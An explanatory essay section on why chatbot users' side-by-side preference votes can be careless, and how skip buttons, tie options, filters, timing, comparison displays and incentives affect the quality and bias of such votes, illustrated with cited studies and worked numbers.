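The method would work less well in an ordinary chatbot. Petrova and colleagues paid people to hold a conversation, so they could reasonably treat a one-word message as low effort. But someone who types "shorter" to a chatbot at work may have read the previous answer closely and know exactly what they want.

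### Whether voters are becoming less attentive

A company can also look for changes in voters' overall attention without judging any single voter. If more people start clicking at random, stronger models should win less often against weaker ones.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. From January to August 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, the stronger model won 66.5% of decisive votes, and its share didn't change from month to month. The margin of error for the whole period was ±1.9 points. Over the same months, the share of votes marking both answers as bad rose by about 14 points for the same pairs of models.

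This is good evidence against a large fall in attention, but it doesn't exclude a moderate one. If the share of random votes rose from 10% to about 20%, the stronger model's margin above 50% would fall by 1.9 points, from 16.5 to 14.6. The stronger model's share also wasn't stable in 2023. It fell in the first months of the data, although there were few votes then, on a small set of early models.

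The result says nothing about how many votes were careless to begin with. Any of the following would produce the same 66.5%.

| Share of decisive votes that are random | How often careful voters must choose the stronger model |
|---|---|
| None | 66.5% |
| 30% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 83.0% |

Some kinds of low-effort voting could also become more common without changing the stronger model's share of decisive votes. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, people who vote by length will often choose them. Other people may click "both are bad" without reading, and those votes don't count as decisive. Chen and colleagues found that the same voters became more likely to reject both answers over time. They attribute this to higher standards or closer scrutiny, but can't tell which. Closer scrutiny would mean that voters were paying more attention.

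Users of a commercial chatbot could also grow tired of being interrupted even if users of a comparison site stayed attentive. A company could run the same test on its own prompts by keeping a few old models unchanged and continuing to compare them, though some users would then get answers from outdated models.

### Who the filters remove

A company can remove the votes it has flagged as careless. Suppose 300 of 1,000 votes are random, and a filter removes 80% of the random votes and 10% of the careful ones. That leaves 690 votes, of which fewer than 9% are random, down from 30%. Losing 70 careful votes seems worthwhile if they resemble the 630 that remain.

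A minimum response time filters out some careful votes, mostly on pairs where one answer is obviously worse, because people can judge those quickly. A larger share of the remaining votes then comes from close pairs, which makes the better model's lead look smaller than it is. Random votes also shrink a lead, so a company might mistake the smaller lead for a sign of random voting and make the filter stricter, which would remove even more of the quick, careful votes.

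The removed users can also have different preferences from those who stay. Imagine that half the votes come from younger users, 60% of whom prefer model A, and half from older users, 42% of whom do. A wins 51% of the votes. If younger users read faster, a minimum response time might remove 40% of their votes and 10% of the older users' votes. A's share would then fall to 49.2%, and B would take the lead even though every voter had read both answers.

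How much a filter can distort results depends partly on how many votes it removes. Removing 1.6% of votes can't change a win rate by more than 1.6 points. BigCodeArena's ranking used about a third of the site's conversations. Some of the others presumably ended without a vote, but a filter that strict could still change a ranking considerably. For instance, requiring at least two turns excludes people who got what they wanted from the first answer.

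A company can check for this by publishing its ranking with and without the filter and comparing the users it removed with those it kept. If it knows which groups lost too many users, it can give their remaining votes more weight. In the example, counting the two age groups equally again would restore A's 51%. Reweighting works only if the younger users the company kept have the same preferences as those it removed. If the fastest readers were experts who could spot a false claim about tenancy law at a glance, giving more weight to slower readers of the same age wouldn't replace the experts' knowledge.

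## Prompt designs that reduce low-effort choices

A company that filters votes has to guess which ones were careless, and it throws out some careful ones by mistake. It can partly avoid this by changing the comparison prompt to give users less reason to click without reading. Hardly anyone seems to have published a test of such a change in a commercial chatbot, so most of the evidence again comes from surveys, paid annotation and coding tools.

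### Skip buttons and opting out

A skip button is meant to reduce random clicking. Someone who doesn't want to compare two answers can skip, and the company gets no vote instead of a meaningless one. But skipping has to be about as easy as voting. In the invented example of the man with the spreadsheet, using a visible skip button was only two seconds faster than clicking at random, and using one hidden in a menu was no faster.

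The company also has to decide when to offer the button. Scale AI offers it before the two answers appear, so their quality and length can't affect the user's decision. But users may still skip legal questions more often than recipes, and busy people may skip more often than others, which would leave hard questions and busy users underrepresented in the votes. Users' opinion of the model they are already talking to can also affect the decision, because someone who is unhappy with it may be keener to see a rival.

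If the skip button is still there after the answers appear, she can also skip because they are long or look the same. This changes which pairs get votes. In an earlier example, random clicking, mostly on long comparisons, reduced model A's share of the votes from 51% to 48.4%. If all those random clickers skip instead, long comparisons supply only 31% of the votes, and A's share falls further, to 47.5%.

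The skip button seems to have made the result worse, but the company can now correct it. It knows how many people skipped each kind of comparison, so it can give short and long comparisons equal weight again and recover the 51%. It couldn't correct for the random clicks because it didn't know how many there were. The correction assumes that people who skipped the long comparisons would have chosen like those who read them.

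An early skip button doesn't help someone who agrees to compare and then finds two 600-word answers. A company could offer the button both before and after showing the answers and record which one the user pressed, to help distinguish users who skipped because they were busy from those who were put off by the answers.

Some users want to turn the prompts off. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, David Young asks OpenAI for a temporary off switch, or for software that detects when someone is deep in their work. He also describes a prompt that appeared late at night while he was talking to ChatGPT about his father's Alzheimer's. A company that stopped showing prompts in such conversations would learn less about which model handles them well, but someone in that position is unlikely to compare two answers carefully anyway.

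### Ties and "both bad"

A user who has read both answers and sees no difference needs a different button from a user who doesn't want to read them. Survey researchers have long argued over a similar option, "no opinion". Some think leaving it out pressures people into inventing opinions, while Krosnick suspected that offering it gives people an excuse not to think.

Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, tested the effect of offering a "no opinion" option in nine experiments across three household surveys. People with less education and people who put little effort into answering were the most likely to choose it, and respondents chose it more often later in the survey. Leaving it out did not lower the quality of the answers, as measured by their consistency over time and how they changed when the question changed. Apparently, many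 people who would have chosen "no opinion" did have an opinion.

These results favor a prompt that forces a choice, as ChatGPT's apparently does. However, surveys about taxes or schools cover familiar topics. Even someone who has never thought hard about taxes probably has a leaning, and a forced answer can reveal it. A chatbot user who hasn't read the two texts has no leaning between them, and if forced to choose can only go by position, length or chance. The people in the surveys had also agreed to answer questions, so a little pressure may have been enough to make them think. A user who wants to finish a spreadsheet may just click faster when pressured.

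A tie button also reduces noise from careful readers. Suppose 30% of users read both answers and see no difference, while the rest prefer model A 55% of the time. If the prompt forces a choice, the 30% pick arbitrarily, and the company needs about 1,600 votes to detect A's lead. If those users choose a tie instead, and the company counts each tie as half a win for each model, it needs only about 1,120 votes. The tied votes still count, but they no longer add random variation.

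People may press the tie button to avoid reading the responses. Companies that pay for comparisons seem to worry about this. The guidelines in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) allow ties only "very, very rarely", for responses that are genuinely indistinguishable or equally poor. This restriction makes sense for these annotators, who have to go through both responses in detail, but less sense for an interrupted user, who may vote for a response without reading if discouraged from choosing a tie.

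A company could test whether a tie button reduces low-effort votes in its own product by showing the button to a random half of its users and comparing how often a strong model beats a weak one in each group's decisive votes. If the button mainly attracts people who had been choosing arbitrarily, the strong model's share should be higher in the group with the button. If that group casts fewer decisive votes but the strong model's share is the same, the button is also removing careful judgments.

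A "both bad" option lets users warn the company that neither answer is good, which a tie doesn't do, but anyone can click it without reading. Young suggests a button that regenerates the response when both answers are unsatisfactory. Dissatisfied users would get something in return for their judgment, and people in a hurry would have little reason to click it because they would have to wait for another answer.

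### When to ask, and how often

Interruptions annoy people less at natural breaks in a task, according to an earlier experiment with students editing documents. Tests on phones suggest that waiting for a break can also speed up responses. In a three-week trial with more than 680,000 users, a Japanese news app held notifications until the phone detected a likely break in the user's activity. This delayed notifications by four minutes on average but roughly halved users' response time.

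A notification can come at a bad time even when someone is already using their phone. *Not So Timely* (2025) studied data from a large Chinese notification platform and found that notifications sent when people turned on their screens reduced their daily use of the app. People usually turn on a phone to do something, so a message at that moment may get in the way. Neither study measured how carefully people answered a question.

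A chatbot can't delay a comparison prompt for four minutes, because the user is waiting for an answer. It could show one answer immediately and offer a second when the user pauses. That would interrupt less, but the user would already have read the first answer and perhaps used it, which would probably create a large position effect. The safer option is to choose which messages get a prompt, for instance by skipping conversations where the user is sending messages in quick succession.

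There is more research on how often to ask. In ambulatory assessment, researchers prompt people to fill in short questionnaires during their daily lives, often several times a day. *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance* reviews experiments that varied the number of prompts. One compared 3, 6 and 12 questionnaires a day for two weeks, and another compared 1 with 6. People who got more prompts answered about the same share of them as people who got fewer. Analyses that pooled many studies gave more mixed results.

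People can keep answering while putting in less effort. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes a small study of people interviewed after many months of repeated questionnaires. They had tried to reduce the burden by answering quickly, and their answers had become more neutral over time. In a comparison prompt, this might appear as faster votes and more ties. But the German panel members in the earlier experiment showed no change over six surveys. Both groups had volunteered to answer questions repeatedly, so chatbot users may tire sooner.

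Companies with many users don't need to risk prompting people often. If ten million people each see one prompt a month and one in twenty answers, the company gets 500,000 votes a month. A limit on prompts mainly hurts small products and comparisons in rare languages or on unusual subjects.

### Giving users less to read

Shorter answers take less time to compare, so they should reduce skimming and reliance on visible cues. But if a company shortens answers for the comparison, it no longer tests the answers its users normally get. If it shows prompts only when both answers happen to be short, it learns nothing about long ones.

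The company could instead help users find the differences. *LLM Comparator* (2024), a tool for developers, colors the words that appear in both responses. If the woman's two explanations shared most of their wording, she could skip four paragraphs and go straight to the exception. But two models rarely explain the law in the same words, so the tool might color little more than common words like "the" and "landlord".

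*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that matches parts of two answers by meaning instead of wording. The software uses a language model to split each answer into short claims, shows the less relevant claims in lighter text, and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. The researchers paid 160 people on Prolific to compare ten pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, five with this display and five with an ordinary side-by-side layout. They counted a choice as accurate if it matched the preference recorded in HH-RLHF.

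Accuracy was 66.3% with the display and 61.6% without it. Among the 138 people who were less than fully certain of their choices, the display helped more, by 6.4 points. It also added an average of 18 seconds to each comparison.

The small improvement raises the margin above chance from 11.6 points to 16.3. By the sample-size formula in the earlier section on rankings, one vote made with the display therefore provides about as much information as two made without it. The display saves time overall if an ordinary comparison takes more than about 19 seconds. This estimate is rough because the true improvement could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large, and it assumes that the recorded preferences are correct.

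Shi and colleagues removed anyone who answered in under ten seconds, so the study doesn't show whether the display helps people who rush. It may not help them, because they have to press a "decompose" button to see the claims and could ignore it. The researchers also excluded pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, which left little chance to see whether the display stops people from choosing by length.

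Highlighting can also create a new cue. If the language model fades a claim that matters, users may overlook it, and their votes will partly reflect the model's judgment. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole. The researchers say the display is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence.

Highlighting does not always help. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), an interface that displayed similarities and differences made it easier to compare sets of responses totaling 50, but not to rewrite an email using nine responses. The researchers suggest that the benefit may depend on the number of responses or on the task. The *DxHF* results show that highlighting can help with only two responses if they take effort to compare, but a user choosing between two pancake recipes probably doesn't need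 it.

### Layout and equal effort

Young asks OpenAI to let users open each answer at full width, which should make reading easier on a small screen. But full width may leave room for only one answer at a time, and people tend to neglect options they can't see. A product could show the two answers as tabs, randomise which one opens first and record whether the user opened the other, since a vote from someone who opened only one answer is not a comparison.

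Both answers should also take the same effort to choose. In Copilot Arena, the top completion had the simpler keystroke. Giving both completions equally awkward shortcuts would remove that advantage but probably reduce the number of votes.

Chi and colleagues made the two completions look alike. Code editors normally show a suggestion in pale text after whatever the programmer has already typed. If their tool had shown two completions this way, the top one would have started partway through a line while the bottom one appeared in full. Early trials suggested that this would confuse people, so the tool repeats the first line and shows both completions entirely in pale text.

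### Making the vote part of the work

Copilot Arena discourages random choices because programmers vote by accepting a completion, which inserts its code into their work. But Chi and colleagues found that the longer a pair of completions took to arrive, the less likely programmers were to accept either one. The tool waits until both are ready so that neither model benefits from appearing first, so the delay depends on the slower model. The researchers therefore began to favor faster pairs while still giving every model enough comparisons, which cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07.

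The paper doesn't report an experiment that delayed completions at random, so waiting may not explain the whole decline in acceptance. Longer completions take longer to generate, and programmers may be less willing to accept them for other reasons. Still, a second or two is a long delay for someone who is typing. A chatbot user who expects to wait for an answer may be more patient.

Code acceptance also measures something slightly different from preference. A programmer may accept a half-right completion because correcting it is quicker than typing it all. Given two completions, they may choose the one that is easier to fix, even if the other is better written. This measure may still suit a company that wants to know which model saves time.

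A product can also check whether programmers keep the code they accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that with a new model, programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters, and the acceptance rate rose by 12%. The two figures measure different things, since people can accept code and delete it later. The new model also responded 35% faster, so some of the extra acceptances may have come from speed instead of better code.

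For longer changes, Arena also tried having programmers highlight code, describe the edit they want and choose between two versions. They have asked for the edit and are waiting for it, so the choice interrupts them less than a suggestion that appears when they pause.

A chatbot could put a reply box under each answer in a comparison and treat the next message as the vote. Users would ask their next question under whichever answer they wanted to continue from, without an extra click. But if a user replied to an answer to point out a mistake, the company would record a vote for that answer. The company would also get no vote from users who found what they needed and left.

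### Persuading people to try harder

One simple way to motivate people to choose carefully is to explain why the answer matters. In *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009) found that students wrote better answers when a question's introduction stressed how much the quality and length of their answers mattered. The same approach might help with comparison prompts, but a long explanation would give people more to read. An honest explanation could also be hard to write, because a single vote among millions matters very little.

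Survey researchers have also asked people to promise to answer carefully. *Research on Interviewing Techniques* (Cannell, Miller and Oksenberg, 1981) describes health interviews in which people who signed an agreement to answer accurately and completely gave fuller and more precise answers. Asking chatbot users for a promise before every comparison would be excessive, but a company could ask once, in the settings, whether they are willing to compare two answers carefully about once a month. Only people who agreed would see prompts, so the votes would probably be more careful but come from a less typical group.

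Asking for a reason makes it harder to choose without reading, but it matters when people learn that they will have to give one. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions*, Tetlock (1983) had people judge a murder case after reading the evidence in different orders. People who learned only after reading that they would have to justify their verdict were still swayed by whichever evidence came first, while those who knew beforehand were not. A comment box that appears after the vote may therefore come too late to change how people read.

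Reasons are also hard to write. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users, several of whom struggled to explain what was wrong with a response even when they knew what they wanted. The researchers then built an interface with six features to help people give feedback. In a test with 20 people, it led to more frequent and more useful comments than ordinary ChatGPT did, but participants did not have to choose between two answers.

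Users can also point to a reason instead of writing it. The annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* highlight the passages they like and dislike in both responses before choosing one. This makes them look at both, but few users would do it unpaid in the middle of a task. A company could instead ask a small random sample of users to tap the sentence that decided their choice. If most of them tapped the first line, that would suggest they hadn't read much further.

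Payment gets more people to take part without necessarily making them more careful. Singer and Ye's review *The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (2013) reports that incentives raise response rates, but the few studies of answer quality mostly found little effect. A chatbot company that rewarded each vote, perhaps with extra messages, would also reward the people who clicked fastest. It could reward only those who passed checks, but then it would be running a paid annotation service inside its product.

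### Forced votes against voluntary ones

Suppose a company shows a prompt to 1,000 users. If everyone has to choose, it gets 1,000 votes, 40% of them random. If users can skip, half do, and only 10% of the remaining 500 votes are random. When a share λ of N votes is random, the votes give about as much information as N(1 − λ)² careful ones, so the required prompt yields the equivalent of about 360 careful votes and the skippable one about 405.

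| Prompt | Votes | Random | Worth in careful votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 1,000 | 40% | 360 |
| Voluntary | 500 | 10% | 405 |

The company learns slightly more from half as many votes. It would break even if about 445 people chose to answer.

In practice, far fewer users might answer. Sharma and colleagues cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, under 4% of which contained any feedback in the user's messages. Clicking an answer is easier than writing a comment, so a voluntary prompt should get a higher response rate. But if only 100 of the 1,000 users answered, with 10% of their votes random, the votes would be worth 81 careful ones. The company would have to show the prompt to 5,000 people to match the 405. Whether that is better than forcing 1,000 people to choose depends on how much an optional prompt annoys people, which nobody seems to have measured.

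These calculations also assume that volunteers like the same answers as everyone else. Suppose instead that 49% of the 500 who would volunteer would prefer model A after reading both answers, compared with 55% of the 500 who would skip. If all 1,000 read carefully, A would win 52% of the votes.

| Who votes | A's share |
|---|---|
| Everyone, after reading both answers | 52.0% |
| Everyone, forced to choose | 50.3% |
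| Volunteers only | 49.1% |

With 1,000 users, differences this small would be indistinguishable from random variation. With a million, the voluntary prompt would produce a statistically significant lead for the wrong model, while the forced prompt would narrowly favor the right one. The forced prompt collects votes from all 500 people who would rather skip, but 350 of them click at random, so only the other 150 votes reflect a preference. If those 350 clicked the longer answer instead, the forced prompt could easily favor the wrong model too.

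Survey researchers' standard way to deal with nonresponse is to choose a random sample of the people who didn't respond and try much harder to get answers from them. A chatbot company could do the same by choosing a random sample of users who skip comparison prompts and offering them a free month's subscription to compare a few pairs carefully. If their choices matched the volunteers', the company could use the voluntary votes with more confidence. If not, it could give the sampled users' votes extra weight to represent everyone who skipped.
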